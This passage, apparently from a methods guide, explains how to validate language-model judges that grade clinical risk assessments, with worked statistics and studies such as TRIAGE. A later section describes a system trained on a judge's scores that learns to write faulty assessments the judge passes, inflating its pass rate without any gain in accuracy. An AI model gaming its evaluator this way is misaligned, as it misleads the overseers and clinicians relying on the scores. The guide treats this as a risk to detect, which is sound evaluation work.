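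A low ECE can hide large errors if they cancel out within a bin. Most people's risk of lung cancer within a year is below 10%, so nearly all of them would fall into the first of ten equal-width bins. A system could predict a 1% risk for people whose true risk is 9%, and a 9% risk for an equal number whose true risk is 1%, and still have an ECE of zero. Bins with equal numbers of patients would reveal this error.

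The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score needs no bins. The table shows the scores when a system gives the same estimate to 100 patients, 10 of whom develop cancer.

| Estimate for everyone | The 10 with cancer | The 90 without | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
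| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

If a share p of patients have the outcome and everyone gets the estimate q, the Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. The best single estimate for all 100 patients is therefore 10%, which scores 0.09. To score lower, a system has to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The system in the ECE example scores 0.088, and it would score 0.080 if it gave its high-risk group 30% instead of 50%.

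That correction might not change anybody's care. Net benefit measures whether acting on the estimates does more good than harm at a chosen threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

A clinic that refers everyone with a risk of at least 10% treats finding one cancer as worth nine unnecessary referrals. In the example, it would refer the 20 high-risk patients, 6 with cancer and 14 without, for a net benefit of 0.06 − 0.14/9, or about 0.044. Referring all 100 patients or none of them gives a net benefit of zero. The net benefit is the same whether the high-risk group's estimated risk is 30% or 50%, because both are above the threshold.

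### Why cases alone reward overestimates

Among the 10 patients with cancer, the order in the table reverses, because a higher estimate is always closer to the outcome when everyone had it. The sensible estimate of 10% scores 0.81, the inflated 50% scores 0.25, and a system that gives everyone a 100% risk of cancer gets a perfect score of 0.

Zeng and colleagues' judge compared TrajOnco with the single agent only on cancer patients, and it graded whether each assessment fitted the known diagnosis. If a developer raised all of TrajOnco's scores by two points and made the rationales more alarming, every assessment in the judge's sample would fit the diagnosis better, so TrajOnco's win rate would probably rise. But the ranking of patients would stay the same, apart from ties at the top of the scale, and healthy people would get more false alarms.

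Some of TrajOnco's actual wins may have come about this way. The researchers could check by counting only the pairs in which both systems gave the same risk score. If TrajOnco still leads in those pairs, higher scores can't explain that lead.

Adding an equal number of controls wouldn't remove the problem. With 10 cases and 10 controls, giving everyone a 10% risk has a Brier score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving everyone 50%. To measure either the Brier score or calibration properly, the sample needs cases and controls in their natural proportions, or the analysis has to weight them to match. In Alipour and colleagues' sample, which was close to those proportions, only about 1.7% of the people TrajOnco flagged had lung cancer. A calibrated estimate for that group would be far lower than the words "high risk" suggest.

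### Outcome bias

A judge that knows the diagnosis may also grade the reasoning differently, even when the reasoning doesn't affect the size of the estimate. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied this effect in people. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, they asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

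The students knew the odds in both versions, so the result of the operation was no evidence of whether the decision had been wise. Baron and Hershey call the result's influence on such judgments outcome bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) describes a different bias, hindsight bias, as the tendency to give an outcome a higher probability once it is known. If Mr Hale got cancer, a judge with hindsight bias would call it obvious from the start. A judge with outcome bias could accept that 20% was a fair estimate and still mark the rationale down if he stayed well.

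The original experiment was small, and each student rated both versions of a case, so some remembered their first answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people who each read one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even those who said outcomes should not count rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). This suggests that telling a grader to ignore the outcome isn't enough to keep it from affecting the score.

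Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence of what the decision-maker knew, if the grader doesn't already know that. Zeng and colleagues' judge had no patient record, so the cancer diagnosis made the claim that a nodule was new more believable. A judge with the record can check the claim directly, and the diagnosis then adds nothing to the grade.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues in which language models compared clinical timelines and their judgments shifted with the outcome, consistent with hindsight bias. This isn't quite the same as outcome bias in grading a risk assessment, so a developer has to test the judge for outcome bias directly.

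### Grading with the outcome hidden, true and reversed

Studies of human bias suggest a design in which the judge grades the same case with different outcomes. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which people rated ten decisions, then rated them again a week later with different outcomes. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors one psychiatric case with three different endings. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so a developer can run all the versions on the same day.

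Jhang used a similar design to test language models' probability estimates in 90 everyday situations. Each model first estimated how likely an outcome was without being told what happened. In other calls, the prompt gave the outcome and asked the model to reconstruct a prediction, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. Jhang paired each situation with either of two outcomes, so the situation couldn't explain a difference in estimates between the two.

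To test a judge, the developer has it grade each assessment three times with the same record and rubric. The first prompt leaves the outcome out, the second states the true outcome, and the third states the opposite. For Mr Hale, one prompt would add that he had a diagnosis of lung cancer within the year and another that he did not. These are invented average grades, out of 5, for 100 assessments:

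| Assessments | Outcome hidden | Judge told "cancer" | Judge told "no cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a high risk score | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 with a low risk score | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

A judge without outcome bias would have about the same average across a row. This judge's average changes by a full point, always in favour of the assessments that turned out right. When the outcome is hidden, the judge scores the two groups almost the same.

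The reversed outcomes are needed because adding any sentence to a prompt can change the grades, and comparing two prompts that both state an outcome removes that effect. The developer should also grade the hidden version twice, to see how much the grades vary by chance, and look at the verdicts on individual criteria. The correct verdict on "States that the nodule appeared after the June 2021 scan" is the same whatever happened to Mr Hale, so if the judge's verdict changes with the outcome, it isn't really checking the record.

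For a pairwise judge, the equivalent figure is the share of pairs in which reversing the outcome changes the winner.

Blinding the judge to the outcome is the obvious remedy, but it may take more than deleting the diagnosis from the prompt. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of the same emergency patients and asked them to choose the diagnosis from 50 groups. The models were right in 25.4% of cases when they saw only information reconstructed from the patient's arrival, and in 45.3% when they read the history from the discharge summary, which a doctor had written after the diagnosis was known. Deleting the names of diagnoses from both texts left the gap unchanged.

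Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the reconstruction also lacked the history a doctor takes at the bedside. Still, an author who knows the outcome can reveal it through what they include. A letter from 2025 about Mr Hale's cancer might describe his weight loss in detail and leave out the January infection. The judge should therefore see only entries written by 4 March 2024, the date of prediction. The specialists who list the required facts for the rubric shouldn't know the outcome either, or they may list mainly the clues that proved important.

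Later records do have one legitimate use, which is to detect whether the system saw them. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a separate check uses the later evidence but doesn't score clinical quality. Every piece of evidence has a random four-character code, so a system that cites the code of a result that wasn't available yet must have had access to it. Without the codes, it would be hard to tell a leaked result from an invented one.

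### Overconfident scores after written reasoning

A judge that isn't shown patients' outcomes can still approve a persuasive rationale for a poor risk estimate. Jang and colleagues studied rationales and estimates together, mainly on the task of predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They found that writing a rationale can itself make the estimate worse.

The researchers first asked two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, whether each of 3,228 patients would die or survive. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they could measure how strongly it favoured "death" over "survival". When the models answered immediately, their confidence in the chosen answer ranged from 50% to 100%. When they reasoned first, it clustered near 100%. For gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence for any patient was 99.98%. A hospital can't use such scores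 to decide which of two patients needs attention first.

Jang and colleagues identify two causes. Many rationales contained a verdict just before the answer (71.7% of those from gpt-oss-120b), which made the answer almost automatic. The rationales also tended to include evidence for only one outcome. Telling gpt-oss-120b to weigh the evidence for both outcomes lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.236 to 0.205.

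The responses about one patient show how one-sided the reasoning could be. The researchers drew ten responses about her from gpt-oss-120b and printed two. The first predicts death because she has needed a ventilator almost continuously, her consciousness is impaired, and her albumin (a blood protein) and platelets are low. The second predicts survival because she needs much less oxygen than at first, her kidneys work normally, and her circulation is fairly stable. It mentions the albumin and platelets but treats them as mild problems. The model's average probability of death over the ten responses was 0.9, so the survival rationale was probably unusual.

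Both texts are plausible. A judge told whether the patient survived could praise the text that matches the outcome for its insight and criticise the other for missing the decisive signs. A judge given her record but not the outcome could reasonably criticise both for giving too little weight to the evidence against their conclusions.

Asking a model to state a percentage, as Mr Hale's system does, avoids relying on the probability the model assigns to a single word. But stated numbers are coarse. When gpt-oss-120b gave a number without reasoning first, seven values accounted for 75.3% of its estimates, and patients with the same value can't be ranked against each other. The researchers could also ask the model many times and count how often it predicted death, but this did better than a single stated number only with about 30 responses per patient.

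### TRIAGE against the outcomes

In response, Jang and colleagues built a system called TRIAGE. It writes one rationale for survival and another for death, then answers without writing a verdict in between. The risk score is the probability of that answer. TRIAGE runs on a small model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on rationales from a larger model, then rewarded it for giving higher scores to patients who died than to patients who survived.

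Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the system flags. The AUPRC averages precision over every level of recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome, rather than 0.5.

The five patients used earlier to explain the AUROC show the difference. From highest to lowest risk score, they were a case, a control, a case and two controls. Precision is 1/1 at the first case and 2/3 at the second. The AUPRC is the average of these, about 0.83, which is the same as their AUROC. If we add 95 healthy people with the lowest scores, the AUROC rises to 0.995 because every new pair is ordered correctly, but the AUPRC stays at 0.83. For a rare outcome such as lung cancer, the AUPRC gives a better idea of how many false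 alarms a clinician will see.

The results below are for a public dataset of 11,988 intensive-care patients, 14.2% of whom died. AUPRC is in percent, as in the paper.

| System | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAGE | 59.0 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.3 | 0.085 | 0.103 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.4 | 0.263 | 0.185 |

Predicting the average risk of 14.2% for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.122. GPT-5.1 does better than that, but gpt-oss-120b doesn't, even though it ranks patients far better than chance. On a second dataset, where the task was to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next six hours, GPT-5.1 scored 0.084, which is worse than the roughly 0.039 from predicting the average risk for everyone.

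TRIAGE had an advantage because it was trained on patients from the same datasets and GPT-5.1 was not. The comparison establishes which estimates were more accurate for these patients, so it is useful for testing the clinicians' ratings, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is better at assessing intensive care patients in general.

### The clinicians' ratings

Two clinicians rated rationales for 30 of the patients, 10 of whom had died. They read four texts per patient, 120 in all, and could consult the record but didn't know the outcome. One text came from TRIAGE, one from GPT-5.1, and one from a version of TRIAGE trained to argue for one outcome only. The fourth listed the measurements that had most influenced STraTS, a conventional model that writes no text. The table shows the clinicians' average ratings, out of 5, and each system's AUPRC on the full test sets.

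| Source of the text | Consistency | Correctness | Helpfulness | Overall rating | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.72 | 4.60 | 4.73 | 4.68 | 49.3 |
| TRIAGE | 4.55 | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 59.0 |
| One-sided version | 4.43 | 4.32 | 3.93 | 4.23 | 43.1 |
| STraTS list | 3.28 | 3.43 | 2.48 | 3.07 | 57.4 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is zero. Four systems are far too few to estimate a correlation, and clinicians had good reason to dislike a bare list of measurements. But anyone choosing a system by these ratings would have picked GPT-5.1, which predicted deaths clearly worse than TRIAGE and STraTS.

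GPT-5.1's lead over TRIAGE in the ratings is doubtful because it came from only one of the two clinicians. Their ICC was 0.61 for helpfulness, 0.35 for consistency and 0.11 for correctness. The last figure is low partly because of a ceiling effect, as one clinician gave 87.5% of the texts the top mark for correctness. Gwet's AC2 was 0.59. The clinicians also differed in strictness, with average ratings of 3.72 and 4.51. With so many top marks, the correctness ratings are little help in judging which of two decent rationales is more accurate.

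Another problem was that, under the helpfulness criterion, clinicians had to rate how far a rationale helped the prediction toward the *correct* diagnosis, but they didn't know which prediction was correct. They could only go by what they expected to happen, so a persuasive rationale for the wrong outcome could get a high mark. The criterion would have been clearer if clinicians had been asked whether the text helped them weigh the evidence.

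The clinicians rated TRIAGE's two-sided rationales 0.62 points more helpful than the one-sided ones, and equally correct. Both raters found the two-sided rationales more helpful, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of them. When a rationale includes the opposing evidence, a clinician can check the prediction against it.

### The judges' scores

Jang and colleagues wanted ratings for 1,000 patients, too many for two clinicians to grade. They first gave language-model judges the clinicians' rubric, but the scores hardly distinguished the systems. They then adapted the IDEA tool to risk of death. For example, where the original tool looks for alternative diagnoses, the judges looked for evidence against the main prediction. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded every text three times, and the researchers averaged the nine scores.

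The prompt avoids several of the faults in Zeng and colleagues' design. It includes the patient's measurements, leaves out the outcome, and instructs the judge not to reward a rationale for matching a "hidden label". It also instructs the judge to penalise extreme estimates that the evidence doesn't support.

TRIAGE scored 7.7 out of 10 and the STraTS list scored 4.0. When GPT-5.1 turned the list into a readable explanation before it was graded, its score rose to 6.7. Better writing and interpretation closed most of the gap without any change in the underlying predictions.

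To validate the judges, the researchers checked whether the judges and clinicians had the same preference between TRIAGE and the STraTS list for each of the 30 shared patients. The two groups agreed on all 30 patients for consistency and helpfulness, and on 28 for correctness.

These numbers are much less impressive than they look, because the contrast between TRIAGE and the list was so large. The judges preferred TRIAGE for all 1,000 patients. A program that always answered "TRIAGE" without reading anything would have agreed with the clinicians about as often, but its kappa would be zero.

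The difficult comparison was between TRIAGE and GPT-5.1, because the model that clinicians rated higher matched the patients' outcomes less well. Jang and colleagues report no judge scores for GPT-5.1's rationales. Testing the judges on this comparison would also require different judges, because GPT-5.1 was one of the three and had written the rationales on which TRIAGE trained for this dataset. It might have scored either model's text higher for resembling its own.

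The researchers also used GPT-5.1 to look for invented facts, and it found serious ones in 1.3% of TRIAGE's rationales. In one, TRIAGE described a patient's troponin (a marker of heart damage) as not elevated, although nobody had measured it. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers instructed GPT-5.1 to be lenient and to pass a rationale when uncertain.

Neither the clinicians nor the judges could tell whether TRIAGE's risk score depended on the evidence in its rationale. The researchers tested this by deleting the measurements that the rationale cited and running the system again. This changed the predictions far more than deleting the same number of measurements at random. A developer could do the same with Mr Hale's record by removing the 2021 scan. If the risk stays at 20%, the statement that the nodule is new probably had little effect on the estimate.

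### Testing whether the judge prefers better estimates

A developer can compare a judge's preferences with outcomes directly. Two systems assess the same 1,000 patients, with cases and controls in their natural proportions, and a judge that can't see the outcomes picks the better assessment of each patient. The developer calculates one Brier score for the preferred assessments and another for the rejected ones. Both sets cover the same patients, so a difference between the scores can't be due to one set having patients who are easier to predict.

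If the preferred assessments score 0.080 and the rejected ones 0.088, the judge tends to pick the better estimates. If the scores are reversed, the judge is probably responding to something else in the text, such as confidence or length. When the outcome is rare, the test needs many more patients, because a few cases can decide the result.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind outside risk assessment, in which a judge gave its highest rank to the advisory system whose decisions led to the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions, and the researchers believe the judge rewarded its long, confident prose. They tested one family of judges on one task, and the outcomes came from rules they had written, so the result shows only that such a reversal is possible.

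## Deciding what the judge's scores may be used for

How good a judge has to be depends on what its mistakes would cause. If it scores the worse of two prototypes higher, a developer loses a few weeks. If it passes an assessment that describes Mr Hale's new nodule as stable, and no clinician checks, a cancer could go undiagnosed. The table orders four uses from the least to the most demanding. Each use requires the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

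| Use | From the record | From clinicians | From outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prototypes | The judge has the record and can check claims against it | They prefer the same prototype as the judge, in a sample from both | AUROC and calibration of both prototypes on the same patients |
| Choosing which assessments a clinician reads | The judge catches planted errors, including omissions | The share of dangerous assessments at each level of the judge's score | Calibration among the assessments that nobody reads |
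| Monitoring a system in use | Automatic checks of every cited value | A new graded sample at regular intervals | Calibration, updated as outcomes arrive |
| Approving a system for patient care | An error rate confirmed by people who read the full record | Experience of using the assessments in normal work | Effects on patients, ideally from a trial |

Comparing prototypes requires the least validation of the judge, because later tests can still catch a bad choice. Screening requires more than it may seem to, because if clinicians read only the assessments that the judge flags, the judge has in effect approved all the others. Monitoring is also delayed, because the outcome of a one-year prediction isn't known until a year later. In approval decisions, the judge's scores can only support other evidence, because they can't show whether patients do better when clinicians use the assessments.

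### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 80% of a system's assessments. The share that clinicians would accept is probably different, because the judge fails some good assessments and passes some bad ones. To find out how often, the developer has clinicians grade a sample. Say the judge passes 95% of the assessments that the clinicians accept and 40% of those they reject. If a is the true share of acceptable assessments, then

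0.95a + 0.40(1 − a) = 0.80,

which gives a = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 assessments, the judge passes about 691 acceptable ones and 109 unacceptable ones.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They also show that the raw pass rate can be too high or too low. With the error rates above, it is too high for any system with fewer than 89% acceptable assessments and too low for any system with more.

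The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the clinicians' sample. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 assessments and clinicians grade a random 100 of them. The clinicians accept 73, of which the judge passed 69, and reject 27, of which the judge passed 11. The estimate that the judge passes about 40% of unacceptable assessments is therefore based on 27 assessments, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 59%. Lee and colleagues' formula accounts for this uncertainty and gives a 95% interval of 61% to 85% for the share of acceptable assessments.

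The developer would get a narrower interval by ignoring the judge. The clinicians accepted 73 of 100 randomly chosen assessments, which alone gives an interval of 64% to 81%. The correction gives a wider interval because it divides by the difference between the judge's two pass rates, here about 0.54, which nearly doubles any error in them. It also doesn't use the clinicians' 73% acceptance rate for the sample.

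Lee and colleagues work out when corrected judge scores are more precise than the same number of human grades. If 73% of assessments are acceptable and the judge is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable ones, it must grade about 87% of them correctly to meet that condition. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

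### Combining a few human grades with many verdicts

Newer methods combine the clinicians' grades with the judge's. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the developer measures how much the judge's pass rate exceeds the clinicians' on the sample they both graded, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the full set. The judge passed 80 of the 100 assessments in the sample and the clinicians accepted 73, so the judge's pass rate was 7 points too high. If the judge passes 80% of all 10,000, the estimate is again 73%.

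A refined version, PPI++, controls how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = clinicians' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all assessments − judge's rate in the sample).

The judge's verdicts show whether the sample was unusually good or bad, and λ sets how far to adjust for that. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 is ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts track the clinicians' grades, and here it is about 0.66. With that value, the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give an interval of 66% to 80%.

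That is as precise as about 155 clinician grades alone, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 55 more grades, which would take a clinician nine hours at ten minutes each. Another million verdicts would barely improve the precision, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample the clinicians graded. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples of yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists other variants, including Bayesian ones that start from prior information about the judge's errors.

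The older correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, has one advantage for monitoring. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the share of acceptable assessments changes, as long as the judge still passes 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Suppose the system deteriorates after the clinicians have graded their sample, and only half of its assessments are now acceptable. The judge's pass rate falls from 80% to 67.5%. Subtracting the old 7 points gives about 60%, which is much too high, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%. If clinicians grade a fresh random sample, PPI++ is the better choice.

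### Borrowing error rates from another system

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them to correct every system's scores can make comparisons between systems badly wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from general test questions rather than clinical text. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

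The judge was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler measures this by the gap between the judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers, which was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++, with a separate human-graded sample for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judge's gaps for them did not differ clearly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

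A developer who compares TrajOnco with the single agent needs clinicians to grade assessments from both. If the judge is much better at spotting one system's faults than the other's, the comparison is doubtful whichever formula the developer uses.

### Which assessments a clinician should read

For screening, the developer has to decide how many needless checks are worth one avoided danger. Let p be the chance that an assessment is dangerous, and suppose missing a danger is C times as bad as a needless check. Skipping the assessment has an expected cost of p × C, and reading it has an expected cost of 1 − p. A clinician should read it if

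p > 1 / (1 + C).

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%. The chance p has to come from clinicians' grades, not directly from the judge's score. These are invented figures for one month:

| Judge's score | Assessments | Dangerous, estimated from clinicians' grades | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 7 or 8 | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| 5 or 6 | 120 | 9 | 7.5% |
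| 0 to 4 | 80 | 20 | 25% |

With a threshold of 2%, clinicians read the 400 assessments that score below 9. This takes about 67 hours and covers 35 of the 38 dangerous ones. If a missed danger is only 20 times as bad as a needless check, the threshold rises to about 5%. Clinicians then read 200 assessments and leave 9 dangerous ones unread. The calculation assumes they recognise every dangerous assessment they read. If they miss some, reading is less useful and the threshold should be a little higher.

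A plain pass or fail may be too coarse for this purpose. In the earlier example, 109 of every 800 passed assessments (14%) were unacceptable. If all 109 were dangerous, and missing one was worse than making about six needless checks, clinicians would have to read every passed assessment.

Clinicians also have to read a random sample of the highest-scoring assessments. An error that the judge regularly misses, such as an omitted red flag, doesn't lower the score, so a hospital that reviews only low scores will never find it. The 0.5% rate in the top row also needs evidence. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, clinicians have to read 149 of these assessments without finding a dangerous one, which takes five months at 30 a month.

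### What ends a validation

A new version of the judge is the simplest change to deal with. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a hospital should fix the exact version where it can. Before switching, it can run the new version on the assessments that clinicians have already graded. Their grades are still valid, so this takes little extra work. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* also recommends regular checks on a fixed set of cases with known answers, with an alert if results move by more than 5%. These checks can detect changes in the judge, but not in the patients or the assessments.

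The judge needs to be checked against new clinician grades at each new hospital, because the records may use other abbreviations or keep scan reports in another place, and the patients may have different illnesses. A judge's strictness can also change with the material. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with physicians on several kinds of clinical answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers on difficult published cases an average of 71 out of 100, where physicians gave 88. It gave answers on emergency patients an average of 82, where physicians gave 78. Correcting for its harshness on the first set would have made its scores on the second set less accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a sharper change, in which the same model's agreement with experts (kappa) fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the medical concepts it was checking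 had been altered.

Buckley and colleagues suggest retraining a judge for each new setting on a small number of local grades. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters, small enough to run inside a hospital. For one set of diagnostic cases, they trained it on 93 physician-scored responses to two cases, and the share of its scores close to the physicians' rose from 46% to 61%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% on that set without retraining, but the retrained model did better than Gemini on the difficult published cases. A judge trained this way also copies the preferences and mistakes of the physicians who graded its examples.

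The most serious threat is a system trained to raise the judge's scores. Three of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review used a judge's scores as the reward for training another model. Such a model can learn whatever raises the score, such as making confident statements about trends, without becoming more accurate. Suppose the true share of acceptable assessments stays at 73%, but the system learns to write faulty assessments so well that the judge passes 70% of them instead of 40%. The pass rate rises from 80% to 88%. The old correction, which still assumes the 40% figure, also gives 88%, so the system seems to have improved by 15 points although the true share hasn't changed.

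The same can happen without any training if a developer tries 50 prompts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. To detect it, the developer needs clinicians to grade outputs produced after the change, and should check whether the AUROC and calibration improved along with the judge's score.

Some rubrics are easy to score well on, even for a system that wasn't trained on them. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words of medical cases and graded its answers with the rubrics from earlier studies. In one set of four cases, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks on every case from 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words). The researchers suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. A developer can try this with Mr Hale's case by giving the system only his age, smoking history and COPD. If that assessment scores nearly as well as the one based on his full record, the rubric isn't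 testing whether the system used the record.

### How often anyone checks the judges

The MedJUDGE review covers 49 studies up to January 2026. In 13 of them, no human expert helped validate the judge. The other 36 used a median of three experts, and only five used 20 or more. The experts ranged from specialists with decades of experience to graduate students, and six studies didn't give the experts' qualifications. No study tested whether a judge's grades stayed stable over time. One judge was in routine use, and four more were prototypes.

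*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies up to February 2026 and is more optimistic. It summarises agreement with experts in three groups of studies:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

These groups make up at most 36 of the 134 studies, and researchers may be more willing to publish good agreement than bad. Agreement also depends heavily on the standard used. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Neither review gives a figure that a hospital could apply to risk assessments.

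Both reviews recommend stricter validation where more is at stake. MedJUDGE, the framework that the first review proposes, has three levels: research, uses in which a person verifies every output, and uses that directly affect care. The middle level requires specialists from several sites and a recheck every quarter. The highest adds continuous monitoring and an outside audit of the tests for bias. A judge that decides which risk assessments go unread arguably belongs at the highest level, because nobody verifies the ones it passes. The framework also sets numerical limits, such as a correlation below 0.2 between scores and length. Its developers describe these limits as starting points that still need testing.

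### Silent trials

Nearly all the evidence on judges comes from old cases. As a next step, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends running the judge in "silent mode". The judge grades real cases as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the results and care doesn't change. For lung cancer, a hospital could run both the risk system and the judge silently for three months, have clinicians grade a random sample, and wait a year for the diagnoses.

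This design prevents the assessments from affecting the outcomes. Once clinicians act on the assessments, a high estimate may lead to an earlier scan, which moves a diagnosis into the one-year window and makes the estimate look better than it was. With hospital readmissions, the estimate can look worse than it was, because extra care may prevent a readmission that the system correctly predicted. The hospital still needs a rule for urgent findings. If the silent system flags Mr Hale's nodule and no doctor has followed it up, somebody has to tell a doctor.

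A silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to the assessments. They may trust a fluent rationale too much, or start to ignore warnings after too many false alarms. The review therefore suggests trials in normal practice for judges that influence decisions. Buckley and colleagues, who are otherwise keen to automate grading, also consider physicians essential for measuring effects on care and human decisions.

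None of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review discussed how the US Food and Drug Administration would classify a judge or who would be liable for its errors. The review advises hospitals to approach the agency early if a judge's output could influence care.

### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for reports starts with whether the figures are raw or corrected and, if corrected, by which method. A report should also give the size of the human-graded sample, the judge's pass rates for good and bad outputs, and intervals, with a note of which sources of uncertainty they include. If it compares systems, it should give the judge's error rates for each one. MedJUDGE adds the exact model version, the dates of use and the settings. The report should also include the prompt, which 40% of the studies in that review left out.

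For the example in this section, the main result could read:

> The judge passed 80% of 10,000 assessments. Three lung specialists graded a random 100 of them and accepted 73 by majority vote. The judge had passed 69 of those 73 and 11 of the other 27. Combining the judge's and specialists' grades with PPI++, we estimate that 73% of assessments are acceptable (95% interval 66% to 80%). The interval accounts for sampling error but not disagreement among the specialists.

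If the judge is poor at separating good assessments from bad ones, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the formula that gives the most favourable estimate.
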